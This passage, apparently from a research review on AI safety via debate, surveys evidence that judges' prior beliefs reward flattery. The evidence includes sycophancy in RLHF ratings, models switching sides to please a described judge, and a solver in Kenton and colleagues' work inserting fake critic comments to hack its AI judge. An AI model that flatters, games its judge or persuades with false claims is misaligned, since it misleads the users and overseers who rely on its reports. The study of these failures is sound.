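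The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it. This would justify treating the push as worse than the switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read about the switch first and 46% if they had read about the push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel suspected that philosophical skill helps people find principles to justify verdicts they have already reached for other reasons.

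A reader objected that philosophers are supposed to work out their principles from their judgments about cases, as reflective equilibrium allows. Schwitzgebel replied that the order of the cases had influenced those judgments, and the philosophers would not have considered the order a good reason for a verdict.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), repeated the test with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Across all participants, 24% rated the push and the switch the same when the switch came first, compared with 45%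 when the push came first. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or already had a stable opinion about them, were no less affected by the order than other philosophers.

Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between saving some of the people in danger for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the researchers described the outcomes in terms of deaths, but 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. This difference could be reasonable if participants took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because experts would presumably know that the researchers meant exact numbers.

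But the finding about principles did not replicate. This time, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect when they read the switch case first and 62% when they read it second. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

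Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* argues that such experiments are unfair to philosophers, because most of them already know the famous cases and so aren't doing the same task as someone reading them for the first time. Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers may have the same unreliable first reactions as other people but discard the unstable ones before building a theory. The 2015 results count against part of this defence, since philosophers who reported stable opinions were no steadier, although people may be wrong about how stable their opinions are. In any case, the judge of an AI debate usually gives a verdict soon after reading it, and the debater learns from that verdict even if it is an unstable first reaction.

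Other experiments are consistent with philosophers being slightly better than laypeople at resisting framing effects. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of misleading framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five people saved than when it mentioned the fisherman killed. The philosophers showed no significant difference. Across all five kinds of framing, though, philosophers were not reliably less affected than laypeople. When Schwitzgebel asked whether the team had corrected for multiple comparisons, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after such a correction, though he expected it to replicate.

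None of these experiments tested loyalty to a group. Philosophers have no reason to prefer reading about the switch first, so the results show that they are vulnerable to irrelevant influences in general, but not that they favour congenial conclusions. Philosophers might notice a political bias more easily than the effect of the order of two stories. Researchers could test this by giving them a matched-materials test of moral arguments, like the legal one that Kahan and colleagues gave court judges.

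### Whether moral debate has a shared craft

Court judges are skilled at handling arguments, but they also work from the same statutes and earlier rulings, they broadly agree on which facts a ruling may depend on, and higher courts can overturn their mistakes. Philosophers have the same skill but much less common ground and outside correction. Only about 60% of them accepted the doctrine of double effect in 2015. A philosopher whose verdict depends on which of two cases came first is also unlikely to find out. Margolis thought that experts learn to see what matters by repeatedly checking their successes and failures, and Rini notes that critics of philosophical expertise doubt that philosophers get the right kind of feedback.

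People agree that some things shouldn't affect a moral verdict, such as a victim's race or the order in which they hear about two cases, but both still had an effect. A profession of moral judges might do better if its members practised on matched cases and learned when they had been inconsistent.

Even then, their training would cover only part of a moral debate. In the debate on assisted dying, survey specialists could probably agree on whether a questionnaire sent to bereaved families would detect pressure on patients, because they share methods for answering that question and can learn from earlier surveys that went wrong. Lawyers and philosophers have no comparable method for deciding how to weigh a dying person's freedom to choose against the risk to someone who feels like a burden.

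## Records of votes in public debates and ratings of AI answers

Most people who judge moral debates are neither lawyers nor philosophers. Members of debate.org spent years debating in writing and voting on each other's debates, and audiences at staged debates vote too. Companies that train chatbots have also collected many human choices between AI answers. These records are closer to AI debate than most laboratory experiments, because people judged whole debates or AI-written answers. But nobody swapped the favoured side while keeping the argument the same, so the records are better evidence of which side people reward than of why they reward it.

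### Votes on debate.org

On debate.org, one member argued for a claim and another against it, usually over three or more rounds. Other members then said which side they agreed with before and after reading the debate. They also awarded points for conduct, spelling, sources and convincing arguments, with convincing arguments worth three of the seven points. Members could state their politics, religion and views on issues such as abortion and the death penalty on their profiles.

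Durmus and Cardie (2019, first presented in 2018) collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*. For debates between a liberal and a conservative, they tried to predict which debater a liberal or conservative voter would give more points. For debates between an atheist and a Christian, they looked only at atheist and Christian voters who had changed their minds, and tried to predict which side had persuaded them. The table shows how often their best predictions were right.

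| Votes | Always guessing the more common winning side | Voter's similarity to the debaters | Language of the debate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal against conservative, politics | 51% | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Liberal against conservative, all topics | 52% | 74% | 57% | 75% |
| Atheist against Christian, religion, changed minds only | 56% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| Atheist against Christian, all topics, changed minds only | 57% | 63% | 61% | 66% |

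In political debates, about four in five voters gave more points to the debater who shared their ideology. An 80–20 split between equally good debaters corresponds to a pull of about 1.4 in the formula that adds the pull of congeniality to the advantage in argument. The hostile and friendly judges in the worked example had a pull of 1.5, so such judges are plausible.

The comparison with language may understate how much argument quality mattered. A model given only the text has to make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, and voters disagreed so often that even a perfect model of this kind would have been right only 75% of the time on politics. Durmus and Cardie also measured language by features such as length, politeness, links, rhetorical questions and exclamation marks, none of which can show whether a debater answered the other side's best point.

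We can't tell from the votes how much of voters' preference for like-minded debaters came from fair prior beliefs and how much from loyalty. Conservative debaters probably argued for conservative positions in most of these debates, and voters could see the debaters' profiles. Voters also chose which debates to read, and people who choose to read a stranger's debate about abortion may hold firmer views than hired judges.

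A second study, *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019), predicted the overall winner of 1,635 longer debates, each with at least five voters. Predictions based on traits of the debaters and voters were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for language, 71% for both together and 57% for always guessing the more common winning side. But the traits included the debaters' experience and past record. Past wins alone predicted the winner better (66%) than similarity to the voters did (63%), perhaps because some people are good at debating. Voters' preference for views they share may also partly cancel out when points from voters with different views are added up.

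### Undecided and committed voters

Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Persuasion of the Undecided*, used the same website to compare voters who had no preference before the debate and chose a side afterwards (4,360 votes) with voters who switched sides (2,642 votes). This time, language predicted the persuasive side better than the voters' traits did, by 67% to 61% among the undecided and 67% to 62% among the switchers.

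Longpré and colleagues found this surprising. Their suggested explanation was that they had included debates on every topic, while the earlier study had concentrated on politics and religion, where people's stated views matter more. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study also tested all topics and still found similarity ahead. The margin was 63% to 61% among voters who had changed their minds, and 74% to 57% in debates between liberals and conservatives. The earlier study also used only debates between people of opposing ideologies, which give a voter's own ideology the best chance to matter, while *Persuasion of the Undecided* had no such restriction.

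Even so, the voter's similarity to the debaters was the most useful trait for predicting choices in both groups. People who call themselves undecided may already lean one way. The study also found that different language features helped to predict the two groups' choices, but most of these differences were under one percentage point and deserve little weight.

This study and the religious half of the earlier one left out everyone who kept the same opinion, and so missed the voters most attached to their views. They show that people who change their minds respond to more than shared ideology. Al Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, studied resistance as well as persuasion, using over 60,000 discussions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Knowing the participants' characteristics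 improved predictions of which arguments would persuade and who would resist.

### What before-and-after votes measure

A single vote after a debate mostly reflects what the audience thought beforehand. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates staged by Intelligence Squared US, found that the side with more support at the start usually had more at the end. The organisers therefore poll the audience twice, and the side that gains more percentage points wins.

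Debate audiences do change their votes. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, examined 119 of these debates and found that the winning side gained an average of 10.3 points among people who had taken a side. The median gain was 15.3 points on science and technology but only 7.6 on politics, where more people probably arrived with firm opinions. One of the largest swings, 38 points, was towards rationing care at the end of life, so large changes can happen on moral subjects too.

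But a gain in points is a poor measure of who argued better. In 2014 the series held a debate on legalising assisted suicide:

| | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| After | 67% | 22% | 11% |

The opponents of legalisation won because they gained 11 points and the supporters gained 4. Yet at the end, three times as many people supported legalisation as opposed it. The supporters had also won over a larger share of both the undecided and the other camp. The scoring rule changed the winner in six of the 88 debates, including this one.

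In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the side that converted a smaller share of its opponents won over more people. At the start, 57% of the audience agreed with the motion and 25% disagreed. The side for the motion converted 44% of those who disagreed, or 11% of the audience. The side against converted only 26% of those who agreed, but this was 15% of the audience because the group was larger.

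The less popular side therefore has an advantage under this rule. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson looked at 27 debates and found that the initially disfavoured side almost always gained. He guessed that giving each side half the time makes them seem more equally plausible. Drutman found the same tendency overall, but it was much weaker in debates on politics and economics. A hired panel that moved towards an unpopular answer might be correcting its bias or just reacting to the equal time.

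Another economist, Bryan Caplan, criticised the method on the website Econlib (2020) after winning a debate under it. He noted that someone who defends a position nobody holds can't lose. He also quoted a colleague who doubted that 30% of one audience had really been undecided about whether it is wrong to pay for sex. Some people may hide their opinion in the first vote so that their second vote counts as a swing.

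Caplan's more serious complaint was that the best way to swing the vote is to make a point that the audience has rarely heard but that instantly sounds good to them. For example, someone arguing against immigration to young Democrats could say that it might hurt poor Americans. Subtracting the first vote corrects for the audience's starting opinions, but not for their readiness to believe whatever suits their values. A debater rewarded for changing minds could still learn to exploit that readiness.

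The size of the swings may not carry over to other audiences either. People who buy tickets to hear both sides are probably more open than most. Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *Vote Choice Formation and Minimal Effects of TV Debates*, used 253,000 observations from repeated surveys around 62 elections in ten countries and found that televised debates had little effect on how people voted, though choosing a candidate is different from judging an argument. But even ticket-buyers sometimes change little. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of its audience changed their opinion in a debate on whether AI is an existential threat. If this is the net change, more people could have changed their opinions, in opposite directions.

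### Ratings that trained chatbots

Developers already use people's choices to train chatbots. Raters compare two answers to the same message, a preference model learns to predict their choice, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the model scores highly. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that this could produce systems that seek approval at the expense of accuracy. The following year, Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that chatbots tended to agree with the views users expressed when introducing themselves, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

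In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in human ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choice when the others stayed the same.

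Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choices, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favored truthful answers, so training a chatbot on their choices would reward accuracy as well as agreement. Together, the 23 features predicted 71% of choices in pairs the team had set aside, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

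Sharma and colleagues then wrote messages containing 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user and explained the mistake with replies that agreed convincingly. Human raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

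The human raters in this test were not the people who held the misconception, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can fool people who don't know the subject, which is a problem for any judge, but they aren't evidence that people prefer to hear their own views confirmed.

Using such a signal had mixed results. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with its preference model. When Anthropic instead sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy fell. Both fell further when the preference model's input included a statement that the user wanted the truth.

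### Do people still prefer agreement?

Sycophancy in AI models became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too sycophantic. By then many researchers blamed human raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation on three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on replies from competing models. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid raters chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment has raters from five countries and aims to capture differences in values.

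An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The last column of the table leaves out the ties.

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen answer agreed less | More agreeable answer won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

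The preference for agreement still appears, but it is far weaker than the four-in-five split on debate.org. Some of it is justified, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, also found that preferred answers were more sycophantic across four datasets, though the differences were small.

The datasets differ most on moral claims. When a user made a contested claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 20 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 15 in HH-RLHF and 3 in Community Alignment. When the grader considered the claim invalid, the difference was 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

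Chatbot Arena voters were often judging replies to their own claims, which may explain why they rewarded agreement so much. Raters who had been thinking about differences in values may have judged more like outsiders. But the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the raters' role is only one possible cause. The grader's labels matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items, so they approximate those researchers' judgments well, but other people might draw the line between "contested" and "invalid" moral claims differently.

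The effect of a modest leaning in the judge can grow during training. The same team trained a small language model with AI judges that followed written marking criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one set of criteria rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. Models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately more often than models trained to show the opposites, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

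People may not object to answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an AI system more when it took their side, even though this left them less inclined to act considerately towards others. If developers treat users' trust as a sign of quality, they will reward the same leaning towards agreement a second time.

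Chatbots also agree more with users when given a description of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. An AI debater given a description of its judge would have the same kind of information.

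## Experiments with AI debaters and judges who already hold a view

When people rate a chatbot's answer, nobody argues the other side. Debate adds an opponent, who might stop judges from simply rewarding answers they already agree with. A few researchers have tested this by asking judges what they believe, showing them a debate between two AI systems, and then asking again.

### COVID-19 claims and two groups of judges

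In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose COVID-19 as their topic because people hold strong and opposing views about it, yet researchers can check many specific claims. They screened 650 people and recruited 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, including one that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

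Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false, and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either of them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right. The judge then answered again. The team collected 448 sessions of each kind.

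| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. According to the paper's summary, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is debate's lead over consultancy. The lead was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics, if anything, more accurate. Among sceptics, the lead was small enough to be due to chance.

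Sceptics gained as much from debate as everyone else, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they accepted unwelcome conclusions. The truth about a claim can suit either group, and the main results don't separate claims where it suited the judge's group from claims where it didn't. If both groups had gained 14 points where the truth suited them and nothing elsewhere, the averages would look much the same.

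In the consultancy sessions, judges ended up on the adviser's side 86% of the time when the adviser argued for their first answer and 60% of the time when the adviser argued against it. Most of this difference came from judges whose first answer was right. They sided 90% of the time with an adviser who agreed with them and 51% of the time with one who misled them. Advisers gained little by agreeing with judges whose first answer was wrong. Those judges sided 81% of the time with an adviser who agreed with them and 75% of the time with one who corrected them, a difference too small to be conclusive.

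These judges may have been too easy to persuade. About half of those who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it, and the share was 60% among mainstream judges. Recchia and colleagues warn that people who think an AI system knows more than they do may defer to it when they shouldn't. Judges who defer too readily can be exploited even though they aren't protecting a favourite belief.

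Debate helped mainly because the opposing debater kept judges from being talked out of a right answer. Judges who started with the right answer kept it 85% of the time after a debate and 69% of the time after a consultancy. Those who started with the wrong answer corrected it at nearly the same rate under both, 45% and 46%.

Judges were least likely to correct the mistakes they were most confident in. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 62% of those with confidence below 40 switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 50% of those between 40 and 70 and 33% of those above 70. A debater who argues for a falsehood that the judge confidently believes can therefore expect to win about two times in three. After a consultancy, 42% of the most confident group switched, but the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

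Consultancy also strengthened mistaken beliefs more than debate did. Mainstream judges who were wrong both beforehand and afterward became 20 points more confident with consultancy and 10 points more confident with debate.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

People's prior beliefs about COVID-19 claims are mixed with their political loyalties, so the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closer to testing prior beliefs alone. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each participant first said which of two general statements they thought was true, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs roughly equal.

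Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. In the other, it funded early research into them and gave up because they weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second. About two-thirds of participants chose the specific statement that matched their general belief.

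Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements, with no information about the judge's beliefs. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It barely changed among the 80 who had a consultancy instead, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups' final accuracy differed by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15, so the evidence that debate improves on a judge's first answer is stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy.

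Debate helped people with a false general belief most, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% for those with a true one. After a debate, 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. Random switching could have produced some of the first group's gain because they started so low, but it would have led right and wrong judges to switch equally often. People changed their minds more often after a consultancy, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their confidence rose by 16 points after a consultancy and 10 after a debate.

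In a further test, 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed the judges' general beliefs, it should have helped them answer both questions.

Judges' accuracy was 50.6% on the debated question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to the related question, since 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% that other judges reached on the question they had seen debated. But 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing, and the 0.8-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of about 14 points, so the benefit may have carried over fully, partly or not at all.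 If debates correct only the claim under discussion, a judge will bring the same mistaken outlook to the next debate, and a debater can exploit it again.

These results provide very little evidence about the effect of identity. Whether exascale computers exist, for example, is not a matter of religious or political loyalty. The closest topic to a moral controversy was laboratory-grown embryo models, but the judges had to decide what scientists were doing, not whether they should do it, and would not have lost friends by changing their minds. The experiment shows that debate can correct some weakly held factual beliefs, which are probably the easiest to correct.

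### How much would agreeing with the judge have earned?

In both experiments the researchers assigned the sides, so no debater could choose to flatter a judge. But in every debate one side defended the answer the judge had given beforehand, so the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much flattery would have helped.

| Experiment | Judge kept first answer | True answer won | True answer won when judge's first answer was right | True answer won when judge's first answer was wrong |
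|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 74% | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Carro and colleagues | 75% | 58% | 89% | 35% |

In both experiments, a debater who always defended the judge's first answer would have won about three-quarters of the debates. One who always defended the truth would have won 70% of the debates about COVID-19 and 58% of those about science. The two strategies differed only when the judge's first answer was wrong, and defending it then would have won 55% of the time in one experiment and 65% in the other.

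The formula that adds a side's advantage in argument to the pull of congeniality can separate the two influences. Suppose the true answer has the same advantage, *q*, whatever the judge first thought, and the judge's first answer has a pull of *c*. The log-odds that the truth wins are then *q* + *c* when the judge starts out right and *q* − *c* when the judge starts out wrong. For the COVID-19 debates, those log-odds are 1.7 and −0.2, so *q* is about 0.8 and *c* is about 1.0. For the science debates, *q* is again about 0.8, while *c* is about 1.4.

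By this estimate, the truth had an advantage in argument, as the founders of AI debate hoped, but the judge's first answer had more influence. That influence was about as strong in the science debates as political votes on debate.org imply, even though hardly anyone has a personal stake in black holes. Ordinary prior belief may therefore be enough to reward debaters for flattering the judge.

However, the estimate probably exaggerates how much prior belief sways judges. Judges tend to start out wrong on claims where the falsehood sounds more plausible, so the true side may have had a harder case to make. The figures for the science debates also depend on only four people who abandoned a right answer. A debater usually won't have information about an individual judge's views. If it has only the majority view in the pool, flattering the judges will help it on questions where they share a mistake,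 but not where their mistakes differ.

### Moral questions and a judge with a known character

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues came closer to testing moral debate. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them about moral choices. In one, a teacher has to decide whether to ignore cheating by a student who has had a difficult year and needs to pass the exam. In another, someone who has promised to drive their brother home from hospital gets a last-minute ticket to a concert they have wanted to see since childhood.

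The researchers asked four AI models each question several times and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' own views. They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's view, and let the model choose a side. When one model had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice.

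All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely departed from their own views when they had no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would be the only adviser, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would have to debate an opponent.

The formal model predicts this for a debater that can choose its own answer, and it happened without any training against the judge; the description alone was enough. But the AI models were following an instruction to win and had almost no other information about the judge. The result shows that they can recognise and use a position that suits the judge, but not that they would do so when asked for honest advice.

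The experiment can't show whether switching would have helped the debaters win, because the actual judge didn't play the one described to them. It was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers had told to be objective. With this judge, the debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own views than against them. Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

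Another possible explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters. AI models often give similar answers to simple moral questions, and this judge tended to choose the same side whoever was arguing for it. When both debaters wrote at the same time, about 85% of its verdicts on a given question agreed. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. In a separate test, a different AI model compared individual arguments and rated those that went against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. If those arguments were better and still lost more often, belief bias in the judge is a more likely reason than the difficulty of lying. But some of the questions have an obvious answer, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications, and any sensible judge would be consistent about those.

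### What debaters learn when they train against a judge

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 could not learn from the verdicts in these experiments, whereas a debater in training would have thousands of verdicts to learn from. Kenton and colleagues trained a model against an AI judge on mathematics problems and looked at how its behaviour changed.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the solver, the solver did not develop these tricks and the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers, which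 nobody could do for a moral question, reached 77.3%.

Training also overrode the researchers' instructions. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. By late in training it rarely conceded, and it quibbled as much as a critic told to make the strongest case against the solver. In another test, the solver was told to give wrong answers but learned to solve the problems properly, because correct solutions won more often.

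Developers therefore can't rely on telling a debater not to flatter its judge, because training will tend to bring the flattery back if it wins debates. Training can also make a debater more honest than its instructions require if the judge rewards accuracy, so the judge's behaviour matters more than the wording of the instructions.

AI debaters may also find it hard to learn how to tell a judge an unwelcome truth. In one test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, although a separate test showed that it could learn to recognise correct solutions. They suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. This judge had no stake in the answers, and a person with a strong moral conviction might be even harder to persuade.

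Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players, as they did with word limits. They also caution that debates about values may turn out differently from debates about mathematics, because an AI judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible or flattering arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped AI judges of code and logic problems only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a moral debate, the judge may have nothing to check the moral claims against, though it can check the factual ones.

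### Can AI arguments move people who disagree?

Two large studies of AI persuasion suggest that people sometimes give up their views, so a debater could win without agreeing with what the judge already believes. Both studies used one-sided conversations, which are more like consultancy than debate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them chat with an AI system or a human persuader, and asked again. The human persuaders included winners of world debating championships, who had chosen the policies and researched them in advance. The AI systems still changed opinions more. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. Some of these people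 may have opposed it only mildly, but the result is strong evidence that judges who already hold a view can be persuaded to change it.

The AI systems persuaded people mostly through the amount of information they gave, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the best human debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. A debater who can't win by flattery might therefore win by overwhelming the judge with claims. An opponent could point out the false ones, but the study didn't include an opponent.

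Most of the change in opinion was also temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A debater in training would keep its full reward even if the judge later returned to their old view.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared open and hidden persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot slipped in arguments against some participants' view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

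The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up during the hidden persuasion, and 40% of that group never saw basic income mentioned. The open conversation is the better comparison for a debate judge, who has to read the arguments.

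Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have fixed opinions about it and it appeals to people in both parties. Even on this topic, the open conversation may have had less effect on people with stronger views, although this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. A shift of 21 points would be surprising on abortion or assisted dying, where opinions are firmer and tied to people's communities.

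These studies only partly ease the worry about flattery. A debater on the unpopular side can change many people's minds, so the judge's leaning doesn't decide the outcome in advance. But a debater that can choose its side has no reason to argue against the judge's view if it can win more easily by agreeing. And since false claims were as persuasive as true ones, changing a judge's mind doesn't prove that the debater had the better argument.

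### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have measured the group identities of human judges and then asked them to decide AI debates on moral questions. Carro and colleagues wrote in 2026 that their own earlier study was the only debate experiment to have used subjective questions. The judge in that study was an AI model.

Other work covers parts of the problem. Rahman and colleagues recorded their judges' politics, but asked them about facts. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) measured people's political attitudes, but had them argue with an AI system instead of judging a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 400 human judges of AI debates, but it concerns biases such as being impressed by jargon or length, which could affect judges in any group.

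Carro and colleagues say they avoided questions about contested values because an experiment on them could show that a debate had changed people's beliefs, but not that the beliefs had improved. To study such questions, they would need to measure something other than accuracy, such as bias or fairness, and they plan to do so in a separate paper.

Researchers could test whether a party's endorsement influences judges by using a little-known moral question on which the parties have no settled position. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the judges that their own party favours "yes" and the other half that it favours "no", then give everyone the same debate. If "yes" won more often among judges who thought their party favoured it, the endorsement must have influenced the verdicts. Some judges might reasonably treat the endorsement as evidence, so the researchers would also need to ask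 the judges whether they thought it should count.

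## Choosing and combining judges

A speech that flatters one judge may put off another. Developers could use this by drawing judges from both sides of a question, or they could look for judges with weaker leanings. The formula from the worked example gives a rough estimate of how much either approach would help.

### A pool with two camps

In that example, answer A has the better arguments by 0.5 in log-odds. Judges who are hostile to A vote for it 27% of the time, neutral judges 62% and friendly judges 88%. If developers draw each judge at random from a mixed pool, A's chance of winning is the average across the pool:

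| Share of hostile judges in the pool | A wins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 62% | 50% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 100% | 27% |

Once hostile judges make up more than about 62% of the pool, the better side loses on average. A pool that represents the public can therefore be a bad one. If 80% of a country dislikes A, a representative sample will train debaters to argue for B.

A balanced pool also makes flattery less effective. With the hostile judge alone, making an argument better or more congenial by the same amount helped A equally. In a balanced pool, improving A's arguments by 0.5 raises its chance of winning from 57% to 65%. Wording that pleases the hostile judges by 0.5 and annoys the friendly ones just as much raises it only to 60%. But if the friendly judges don't notice the flattery, perhaps because it quotes someone only the other camp knows, the chance rises to 63%.

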